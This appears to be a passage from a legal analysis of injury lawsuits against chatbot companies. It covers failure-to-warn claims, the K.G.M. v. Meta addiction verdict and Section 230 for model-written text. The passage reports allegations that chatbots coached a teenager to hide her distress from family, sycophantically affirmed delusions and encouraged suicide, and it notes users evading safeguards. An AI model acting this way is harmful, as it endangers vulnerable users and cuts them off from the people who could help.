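In California, a company can be strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that it knew about or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available when it distributed the product. It need not warn of dangers that ordinary users would recognize. A user who reads the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may expect a wrong date in an essay, but she does not learn from it that she may become dependent or that long conversations may reinforce a delusion.

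These claims also depend partly on whether the defendant's service counts as a product. Kuhl dismissed the negligent failure-to-warn claim along with the others because the plaintiffs had framed it as product liability. She did not decide whether they could bring it as ordinary negligence, so plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases would be wise to plead both theories.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that somebody would have seen the warning and acted on it. A plausible claim failed on this point in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004). A widow blamed her husband's suicide on an antidepressant and argued that Pfizer should have warned his doctor about the risk. The Ninth Circuit upheld summary judgment for Pfizer because the doctor had not read the information that came with the drug, and the widow had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed his decision to prescribe it.

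Courts in some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, unless the defendant shows otherwise. California courts have declined to adopt that presumption. Leah's own statement that she would have stopped is evidence, but a jury may discount it because she now knows what happened. Her earlier behavior would be more convincing. It would help her case if she had once quit another app after reading about its effects on sleep, and hurt it if the log records her dismissing a dozen notices in a row.

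A warning may do more good if it reaches someone other than the user. In *Garcia*, Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since the complaint concerns her son's use, not her own. That is a fair question for trial, and the answer depends on where the warning would have appeared. A parent might not see a message inside a teenager's chat, but she might read an app store listing or an email asking her to approve an account.

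The suit over the 13-year-old's school laptop shows why the location of a warning matters. According to EdTech Law Center, the girl never looked for Gemini, which appeared one day in Google search. She would therefore have missed a warning on a download page. Her lawyers allege that Gemini coached her to hide her distress from her family and that neither her parents nor her school received an alert. If that is true, an alert might have given the adults information they had no other way of getting. She would still have to show that they would have read it and stepped in.

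For adults who use a chatbot alone, a warning is hard to time. Leah could easily have acted on one at message 50, but she was asking for recipes and had little reason to think it concerned her. By message 1,800 it plainly did, but she might have been unable to stop. Kirk and colleagues found that some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, which suggests that a user could agree with a warning and keep using the chatbot. The best time may be in between, when she has begun to withdraw from her friends but could still change her habits. A plaintiff who proposes a warning at that point must show that the software could have detected that she had reached it.

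A delusional user may not understand a warning as the company intended. Google says that Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas it was an AI. A man who believes that a company is holding his conscious "wife" captive could think she was forced to write that. His family would have a better claim if it could show that a warning early in the two months would have reached him before he formed the belief.

A warning to the user also does little to protect other people in danger. Suzanne Adams's estate would have to show that a warning would have led her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, to stop using ChatGPT or seek help, or that she would have seen it and protected herself in time.

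A company may defeat a dependent user's failure-to-warn claim by showing that a warning would not have helped her. That argument weakens its defense to her design claim, because it can no longer argue that an on-screen notice would have made the product safe. Under the Third Restatement, a warning generally does not excuse a company from making a reasonable design change that would have removed the danger.

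## Harm from design told apart from harm from content in the social media trials

A Los Angeles jury has already had to separate the design of an online service from what a user saw on it. *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which ended in a verdict in March 2026, was the first social media addiction case in the United States to reach a jury. As in most of the chatbot suits, the injury built up gradually, and the plaintiff did not blame any single post.

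### The claims that went to trial

Kaley G.M., who was 20 at trial, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*. She alleged that features designed to hold her attention had made her use compulsive, and that this contributed to depression, anxiety, body-image problems and self-harm. The best known are infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so a feed never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. More than 1,600 plaintiffs had joined the coordinated litigation. The court tried her case first as a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties judge what the others are worth.

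K.G.M. sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, along with Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Her remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn, because Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected product liability in 2023. All four companies asked for summary judgment, which Kuhl denied on November 5, 2025, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025).

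The companies argued that other people's posts and videos had harmed K.G.M., and that Section 230 protected the companies from liability for that content. Meta said that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch it. Kuhl answered that a company can be liable for a feature even if it "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful". K.G.M. had testified that she used Instagram rather than Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Kuhl accepted that her reason for starting might be relevant, but pointed to other evidence that Instagram's features had affected her continued use. Chatbot plaintiffs can draw the same distinction between why someone started using a product and why they continued. Adam Raine's parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, which does not explain why he was allegedly having hundreds of chats a day seven months later.

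Kuhl relied largely on K.G.M.'s own testimony as evidence that the features had harmed her in particular. K.G.M. said that infinite scroll had harmed her, that autoplay on YouTube had contributed to her addiction, and that TikTok's endless feed had interfered with her sleep. On general causation, an expert witness, Dr. Bagot, testified that such features can cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described. Kuhl thought that was enough to go to a jury. She reasoned that because K.G.M. had used Snapchat and its features could cause such harms, a jury could conclude that they had. A stricter judge might have wanted more evidence that Snapchat had harmed K.G.M. herself.

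ByteDance objected that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she used TikTok. Kuhl let the jury decide whether TikTok had made them worse.

The companies also argued that a warning would have made no difference, because neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read the terms of service. K.G.M.'s expert on warnings replied that an effective warning would have to be large and prominent. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from an episode of "60 Minutes", long after her daughter had begun using the apps. If she had known earlier, she said, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Jurors might discount that as hindsight, but Kuhl held that it was for them to decide.

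Kuhl also refused to rule separately on 20 injuries, features and warnings that Meta wanted to remove from the case. Under California procedure, a judge can grant such a request only if it disposes of an entire claim, and she held that harm from one feature is not a separate claim from harm from another feature of the same platform. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, the same rule would make it hard for OpenAI to remove memory, notifications and sycophancy from a negligence claim one at a time before trial.

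### What the jurors decided

Snap and TikTok settled before trial, and the case against Meta and Google took almost eight weeks to try. The law firm Barclay Damon recounts in a podcast that Meta's lawyer asked the jurors, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" K.G.M. was challenging certain features, so the jurors had to imagine Instagram without those features rather than no Instagram at all. But jurors who thought that removing the whole app would have changed nothing could hardly find that removing infinite scroll would have helped. Google argued that her use of YouTube had peaked when she was young and then declined.

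On March 25, 2026, the jurors answered seven questions about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026):

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
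5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have given one?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, and yes again to the same questions about YouTube on a second form from the Los Angeles Superior Court. Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026) says the jury found that the companies "knowingly designed dangerous products". But the jurors found negligence in design or operation, and the third question allowed them to answer yes if a company did not know of the danger but should have.

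The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026). They split 10 to 2 on negligent design, foreseeability and harm; California requires nine votes in a civil case. They set compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. They also found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, as the Daily Journal reports. Meta owes $4.2 million of the $6 million total.

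The 70 percent is Meta's share relative to YouTube, not the share of K.G.M.'s illness that Instagram caused. The damages form, also from the Los Angeles Superior Court, had lines only for Meta and YouTube, and the two figures had to add up to 100. Jurors could not assign a share to her childhood, her own choices or the companies that had settled. They also did not have to identify which feature had harmed her or which of her conditions it had caused.

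An interview published by American University (2026) goes too far in concluding that the law "neutralizes" the defense that teenage mental health is complicated by accepting that an injury can have several causes. A company can still win by persuading jurors that the plaintiff would have become just as ill without its negligence. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case were evidently not persuaded, although Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, describes her life as "full of trauma" and notes some evidence that social media had helped her cope with it.

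### How jurors were told to set content aside

Kuhl explained the distinction between design and content in her jury instructions, which Calvert (2026) quotes in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*. Jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could hold it liable only for harm caused by a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation.

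Under these instructions, a single moment of use can involve both something jurors could consider and something they had to disregard. Suppose autoplay starts a video about extreme dieting. Jurors could consider the design feature that started a video without the viewer asking for one, but they had to disregard the platform's choice of that video, because it is a recommendation.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate the harm caused by design from the harm caused by content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design features matter only because of the content they deliver. Its example is an Instagram on which every post shows paint drying, which would addict nobody even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Goldman calls the line between design and publication "illusory", because the companies' offerings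 consist of other people's content and the features are decisions about how to present it. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, a commentary on a similar case in Massachusetts, compares those decisions to a newspaper's choice of front-page stories.

Meta made much the same argument when it asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence had repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s problems to what she viewed, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Kuhl denied the companies' motions on June 9, 2026. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She added that the jury had received repeated instructions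 not to consider content.

### Whether anyone can follow that instruction

The paint-drying example shows that content is a necessary part of the cause, but the features may be necessary too. If a hospital pump sticks open and gives a patient too much morphine, the fault helped cause the overdose, even though it would have been harmless had the pump held only a little salt water. To test whether the fault caused the harm, a jury imagines the same morphine flowing at the correct rate.

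Jurors can test infinite scroll in the same way. They imagine that K.G.M. saw the same posts in a feed that stopped after a while, and ask whether she would have been healthier. This is the ordinary method of correcting the negligent conduct and leaving everything else alone. The paint-drying example keeps the feature and replaces the content, which tests whether the content was a cause, though the feature and the content can both be causes.

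The method has problems when a feature and the content do more harm together than either does alone. Suppose researchers followed four groups of 1,000 similar teenagers for a year and counted how many in each became depressed. The figures are invented, and the "harmless" posts are entertaining enough that people still watch them.

| What the teenagers see | Infinite scroll and autoplay on | Both features off |
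|---|---|---|
| The posts they actually saw | 60 | 25 |
| Harmless posts | 20 | 10 |

With the actual posts, the features add 35 cases. A teenager picked at random from the 60 who fell ill has a 58 percent chance of being one of those 35, which is more likely than not. With harmless posts, the features add only 10 cases, perhaps through lost sleep. If the law counts only harm the features would cause regardless of what people watched, her chance is 10 in 60, or 17 percent, and her claim fails. The other 25 cases occur only because the features led teenagers to see more of the harmful posts.

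Kuhl's two rulings seem to imply different answers for those 25 cases. In November 2025, she wrote that a feature can lead to liability when it draws a user into consuming harmful content, a standard that would include those cases. Her June 2026 phrase, "regardless of any of the content", describes evidence that would satisfy even the narrower view. She may have thought that K.G.M. had enough evidence under either view. The verdict does not show which comparison the jurors made, because no question on the form required them to choose.

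The choice matters more for some of K.G.M.'s injuries than for others. Lost sleep depends mostly on how long a teenager stays up, whatever she is watching. A distorted view of her own body probably depends more on the pictures she sees, or on the appearance-altering filters some platforms supply. The jurors awarded one sum for all of K.G.M.'s injuries. A future court could ask jurors to answer separately for each kind of injury, which would make it easier to check how they separated harm from design and harm from content.

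The critics' example therefore does not defeat the distinction between design and content, but Goldman's doubts about applying it have some merit. A juror who has heard weeks of testimony about a girl's self-harm may struggle to disregard distressing posts. Appeals courts are unlikely to overturn a verdict for this reason alone, because they generally presume that jurors follow their instructions.

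Calvert also relays an objection by the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky that all media try to hold people's attention. Television series and novels use cliffhangers for the same reason that Instagram uses infinite scroll. This is mainly an argument about breach, because a novelist whose cliffhanger keeps a reader up all night may well have caused the lost sleep without doing anything wrong. K.G.M. had to prove both that the companies' features held people's attention and that the companies were careless toward children.

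### Appeals, other trials and the settlement with the states

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July 2026. YouTube appealed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither appeal has a reported decision. The appeals court could uphold the verdict, order a new trial with different instructions, or hold that the law protects the features themselves. Even if the verdict stands, a jury's decision does not bind other courts.

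Meta settled in the second Los Angeles bellwether trial during jury selection in late October 2026. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Snap was the only defendant left.

The day before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, and it imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act. In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to take measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general plans to spend the money on young people's mental health and on education about social media. Another New Mexico judge ordered Meta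 to pay $25 billion in October, but that was for misleading Facebook users about matters such as privacy and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Because the jury's $375 million verdict was for deception, it is a closer model for the states now suing OpenAI than for the Raines.

The federal cases are before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California. School districts have brought more than 800 claims across the state and federal litigation, according to Hollingsworth LLP. The first federal bellwether trial was due to start on June 15, 2026, but the parties resolved the case days earlier, so it produced no verdict on causation.

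In August, Gonzalez Rogers then began a trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. She had planned to remind the jurors every day that Meta could not be liable for other people's content, Schrager reports in the Daily Journal. Meta settled before they reached a verdict, agreeing on August 26 to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

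The proposed settlement indicates how a platform might change its design without removing anyone's posts. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, forced pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks, and limits on "like" counts. But it also promised content controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, so the states evidently thought that changing the features would not be enough. The settlement does not decide whether the old design injured anyone, though it does suggest that Meta considers the new limits feasible.

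### What carries over to chatbots

The *K.G.M.* jury accepted that a service can injure someone gradually, through features that affect how she uses it, even when no one identifies a particular post as the cause. Chatbot plaintiffs need a jury to accept the same about a conversation. The case also supports plaintiffs who were already unwell, since K.G.M. got a trial and won damages despite evidence of earlier trauma.

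K.G.M. could describe to the jury how infinite scroll and autoplay affected her. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT left them with psychosis, could testify similarly. Adam Raine cannot, so his parents will have to rely on the log and on experts. Because K.G.M. survived, the jury never had to consider whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation. Bagot's opinion was about social media, so chatbot plaintiffs will need their own expert on general causation. That expert will have newer and less extensive research to work from, although evidence about notifications may carry over.

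The largest difference is who produces the content. The posts on Instagram came from other users, which is why Kuhl had to tell jurors to set them aside, whereas ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. Whether jurors may consider those replies depends on Section 230 and free speech law. If they may, a plaintiff can blame the memory feature and the words together, and all 35 extra cases in the table would count.

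If a court does require the separation, jurors will find it much harder to make for a chatbot. A YouTube video exists before autoplay starts it, so a jury can imagine the same video without autoplay. A chatbot's reply does not exist until the model writes it. Leah's chatbot would have written different replies without its memory feature, and a less sycophantic model would have written different ones again, so the jury cannot remove a design feature and keep the words the same.

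Harm from design can be separated from harm from content for a few features. Jurors can imagine Leah receiving the same kind of replies but no notifications, or reading the same replies until a daily limit ended the session. A plaintiff whose judge follows Kuhl closely might do best to lead with notifications and the lack of a stopping point. The settlement with the states includes a version of each. It would still be hard to connect those features to a death.

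The evidence also makes it hard to separate design from content in practice. The chat log is the plaintiff's best proof that a chatbot caused the injury, and jurors would have to read it to judge whether the model was sycophantic. A judge could hardly give them thousands of replies, some allegedly encouraging suicide, and then tell them to disregard their content.

The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns of the opposite danger, that a plaintiff could relabel any objection to a chatbot's words as an objection to its design, since nearly everything it writes reflects some design decision, from its training to its memory. The think tank would allow claims only against a mechanism that creates a foreseeable risk independently of what the chatbot communicates. It accepts that a developer who markets a chatbot as a companion may struggle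 to deny responsibility for users who come to rely on it.

R Street is right that "design" is too broad a word to limit liability for chatbots. But its own test has a serious weakness, because it could exclude sycophancy, which does harm only through what the model writes. Training a model to agree with a delusional user is a choice a company can make carelessly, and no stranger's post comes between that choice and the user. A court could instead limit liability by requiring plaintiffs to show, as R Street also recommends, a specific choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution, and proof that the precaution would have prevented the injury. The last is the hardest for plaintiffs, and requiring it would protect companies from many weak claims even if jurors could consider every word of the conversation.

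## Section 230 and text the company's own model writes

Judge Kuhl told the *K.G.M.* jurors to disregard other people's posts because of Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for content someone else provides. If the statute also covers a chatbot's replies, a plaintiff could prove that those replies caused her injury and still lose. Her only remaining complaints would be about features such as notifications, which are hard to connect to a serious injury. Coverage depends mainly on whether a reply comes from the company that runs the model or from someone else.

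### The words of the statute

The central rule in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* prevents courts from treating an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information" that came from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The statute overrides conflicting state law, including tort law.

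Congress passed Section 230 in response to two New York decisions, which the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts recounts in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Both concerned text that the defendant company had not written. In 1991 a court refused to hold CompuServe liable for a newsletter it carried, because CompuServe had little control over the contents. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory posts because it had removed some offensive ones. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all, and Section 230 removed that incentive.

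Courts usually apply a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a Ninth Circuit case about indecent profiles of a woman that her former boyfriend had posted. Section 230 bars a claim if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service,
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and
3. the information came from another content provider.

Barnes could not sue Yahoo merely for leaving the profiles up. But the court distinguished her claim that Yahoo had promised to remove them, because a company's own promise can create a separate duty, as Cistulli explains in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* could use the same distinction, since she alleges that OpenAI promised "appropriate action" against the man who was stalking her.

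A chatbot company can easily satisfy the first part of the test, so the dispute is over the other two.

### When a service becomes responsible for content

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for housing to answer questions about matters such as their sex and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that a site loses Section 230 protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the content". Roommates.com had written both the questions and the possible answers, so it could be liable for that part of the profiles. It remained protected for what users wrote in an open comments box.

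Most courts have held that recommending a post is not a material contribution to it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook from claims by victims of Hamas attacks, although its algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, decided the same year, the Ninth Circuit considered a social network that had recommended groups and sent notifications to a man who died from heroin he had bought using information from another user. The court regarded those features as neutral tools.

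In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit rejected a product liability claim that Facebook's algorithm had steered racist content to users likely to sympathize with it. The plaintiff could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content over another, so her claim still depended on what other people had posted.

Claims about a product's design can fall outside Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a negligent design claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged young drivers to speed. The court reasoned that Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted.

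The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. That holding is hard to reconcile with *Force*, and the US Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict.

A chatbot plaintiff may not need to rely on *Anderson*. In *Force*, *Dyroff* and *M.P.*, someone other than the defendant wrote the harmful text, and the courts rejected the plaintiffs' argument that promoting it made the company responsible. When a model writes the text, a court can reject immunity without ruling on recommendations.

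### The Massachusetts ruling

Massachusetts alleges that Meta designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively, through features such as infinite scroll, frequent notifications and posts that soon disappear. On April 10, 2026, the state's highest court unanimously held that Section 230 did not bar the claims. It was the first state high court to consider the question, according to Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *SJC* (2026).

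The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts used defamation law to interpret "publisher". It concluded that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for distributing information and is based on the information's content. The state's claim about addictive features did not meet the second condition because it was "indifferent as to the content published". Meta argued that the features could not addict anyone without posts to look at. The court held that the features' need for some content was not enough to meet the condition, much as a but-for cause is not always a legal cause.

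In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman attacks the decision. He points out that the court analyzed "publisher" at length but ignored "speaker", which appears in the same phrase. He also says it relied on a 2022 Fourth Circuit decision that the circuit has since implicitly repudiated. His main objection, which he also raised to the *K.G.M.* verdict, is that presenting a post is part of publishing it. He predicts that plaintiffs will always sue over the design choices that promoted a harmful post if doing so lets them avoid the statute.

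The opinion's omission of "speaker" is a gap, although including the word might not have helped Meta, since people are normally liable as speakers for what their words convey. Goldman's prediction seems overstated, because a claim that Instagram promoted harmful posts over harmless ones depends on what the posts contained and so would still treat Meta as a publisher under the court's own test. The court cited *M.P.* with approval on this point.

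The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a chatbot plaintiff could use its reasoning for some design claims. Suppose Leah complains only that notifications kept her awake. Section 230 would not bar that claim even if a court thought the chatbot's replies were other people's information. In that case it would bar a claim about sycophancy, which depends on what the model writes, so to bring that claim she has to show that the replies are the company's own.

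### Whether the model's sources make the text someone else's

A company claiming immunity argues that the chatbot's reply is information from another content provider, because the model draws on text other people wrote and the user's prompts shape what it produces.

The first premise is true. Models learn from a great deal of other people's writing, and some also search the web. The company can add that the U.S. Code expressly includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the services Section 230 covers. That suggests Congress expected some services to process information as well as carry it.

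But that definition settles only the first part of the *Barnes* test, whether the defendant is the right kind of service, and not who provided the information. The people whose writing was in the training data did not write the replies that Leah received, just as the authors a novelist has read did not write her novel. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), thinks immunity will often survive when software extracts quotations or snippets, but that a chatbot generating new text for a particular user is much closer to authorship.

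### Whether the user's prompts make it someone else's

The second premise is harder to answer because the user does help determine what the model writes. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that AI-generated content depends on the user's input and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. On that view, a generative model is as neutral as the tools in *Dyroff*.

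The closest authority against this argument is *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements. Investors said they lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes one ad in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private investment group. The investors alleged that the scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, which uses AI to add new wording and images to an advertiser's message.

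On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's tools would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta", as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Seeborg is also the judge in *Lyons*, the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate against OpenAI, so his reasoning may matter more there than another trial judge's would.

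Seeborg reached the opposite result the same day in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used their likenesses in similar ads and that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. He held that Section 230 barred the claims because the scammers alone had created the false content. The important difference between the cases was whether Meta's software had allegedly written part of the message.

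Doe's suit is the closest comparison among the chatbot suits. OpenAI could argue that the accusations in the clinical-looking reports about her came from her former boyfriend, not ChatGPT. Under *Bouck*, she could answer that ChatGPT contributed the authoritative form, which made the accusations more damaging. Most other plaintiffs have an easier argument because they blame replies in which the model itself allegedly introduced something harmful.

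*Bouck* is still limited as a precedent. Seeborg assumed that the allegations were true and treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a factual dispute, and the case concerned financial loss. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) compares *Bouck* with *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 case about Meta's advertising tools in which the same federal court also declined to set a fixed rule. Another judge on that court had held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that a website keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. That is consistent with *Bouck*, because removing posts does not involve writing them.

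The investors eventually lost on other grounds. On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because a federal statute bars state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of certain securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their claims within the statute. Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar difficulty. Emphasizing that the words are OpenAI's own weakens the Section 230 defense, but a judge who follows *Garcia* may then see their product liability claim as a complaint about ideas and expression rather than design.

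### Why both premises together are not enough

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because a content provider can be responsible "in part", so one piece of text can have several providers. Leah may be partly responsible for a reply because she asked for it, but the company is too, because its model wrote the words. Under *Roommates.com*, the company loses its immunity if it contributed materially to what made the reply harmful.

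A company might also call its model a neutral tool because the company cannot predict each reply. Law professor Jess Miers, quoted in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), responds that chatbots are tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions. That overstates developers' control, but they do choose what training rewards and what instructions the model receives. The Raines allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT never to quit a conversation about self-harm. If so, that instruction was OpenAI's own contribution, regardless of what Adam typed.

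Another version of the argument treats the chatbot as the other content provider. That would leave an injured person with nobody to sue, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out about libel. It also fits the statute poorly, because a content provider must be a "person or entity" and a computer program is ordinarily neither.

Brown reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute decades after it passed, so his view is persuasive mainly because it matches the text. For ordinary replies, the argument for immunity seems weak to me because it requires a court to overlook the statute's words "in part".

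### Text with more than one source

A company has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection for chatbot text that a user wrote. Users of Character.AI, for example, have made more than 18 million chatbots, according to CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company for Violating Privacy*. Suppose a user writes a description of a cruel, possessive boyfriend and an opening line for him, and a teenager then talks to the character for months. The description and the opening line are the first user's information, but the company's model wrote the thousands of replies that follow. Under *Bouck*, the description would only have inspired those replies.

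How the teenager's lawyers frame the claim could decide whether it survives. If they argue that the company should have removed the character, the claim resembles the one that failed in *Barnes*. Courts still protect services that host other people's harmful material. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge dismissed, with permission to amend, a suit over other developers' scam apps in Google's store. The lawyers would do better to argue that the company's model should not have written abusive replies to a child, no matter who described the character.

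A chatbot that repeats a web page is more like a search engine. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court protected Google even though it had converted scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. Cistulli cites the case for the rule that Google is not responsible for displaying harmful material it did not originate. If a chatbot quotes a dangerous passage verbatim and names the source, the company has a good argument for immunity. The argument is weaker for a summary, and weaker still if the model introduces an error or tells the user that the advice suits her, because those additions did not come from the page.

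Partial immunity could also change the result on factual cause. In the invented example, Leah falls ill if her score passes 2,000. Suppose a careful company would have prevented 1,100 of her 3,000 points, including 300 from web pages that the chatbot repeated. Her score would then have been 1,900, and she would have stayed well. If Section 230 protects the company for the repeated pages, the jury can remove only the other 800 points. Her score would then be 2,200, and she would lose on causation even though most of the harmful text was the company's own.

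When a user steers a conversation for months, the log can help show which ideas came from the user and which came from the model. If Leah asks the chatbot to correct the spelling in her diary, the despair in the corrected version is hers. If she writes that her friends despise her and the chatbot agrees, the agreement is the model's, even though the belief came from her. Plaintiffs who complain of sycophancy are objecting to that agreement. A long conversation does not make the replies any more hers, although it may make it harder to tell who introduced an idea.

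Miers thinks it would be hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around the chatbot's safeguards. A court could reasonably find on those facts that the company was not careless, or reduce the damages because the user was also at fault. But the facts give little support for immunity, because the model still wrote the reply. Goldman has suggested that courts might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators, though there is no clear precedent for this.

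### Which companies have raised the defense

OpenAI argued in its response to the Raines' complaint that Section 230 bars their claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI can make the same argument in the other coordinated ChatGPT cases, but the judge there has not yet issued a reported ruling on it.

Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology told Nolan in October 2025 that Character Technologies had not raised Section 230 in *Garcia*. The company relied instead on free speech in its motion to dismiss, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Furlong, whose organization worked on the suit against the company, took the omission as a sign that such companies doubt the defense applies to chatbots. That is plausible, but the company may also have preferred not to argue that its characters' words were someone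 else's while claiming constitutional protection for them.

In other cases, companies have emphasized defenses besides Section 230. Google's reported objections in *Gavalas* concern product liability and unfair competition law. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that it lacked knowledge and owed no duty, according to Law360, and has also relied on free speech. A company that leaves Section 230 out of its first motion may still be able to raise it later.

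As of December 2026, no court has issued a reported ruling on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company in a suit over physical or psychological injury. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring said courts had still not resolved Section 230's application to generative AI products.

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case under Section 230 (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The decision let about 2,400 social media addiction suits continue, but it did not settle how the statute applies to them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. Massachusetts does allow an immediate appeal.

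Cope objects that the Ninth Circuit's rule will force services to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can get a case dismissed. The rule helps the plaintiffs in *Lyons* and *Gavalas*, both of which are in federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. If the judge rejects the Section 230 defense, the plaintiffs can ordinarily proceed to discovery without waiting for an appeal and obtain the internal records and old model settings they need to prove causation.

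## Free speech as a defence

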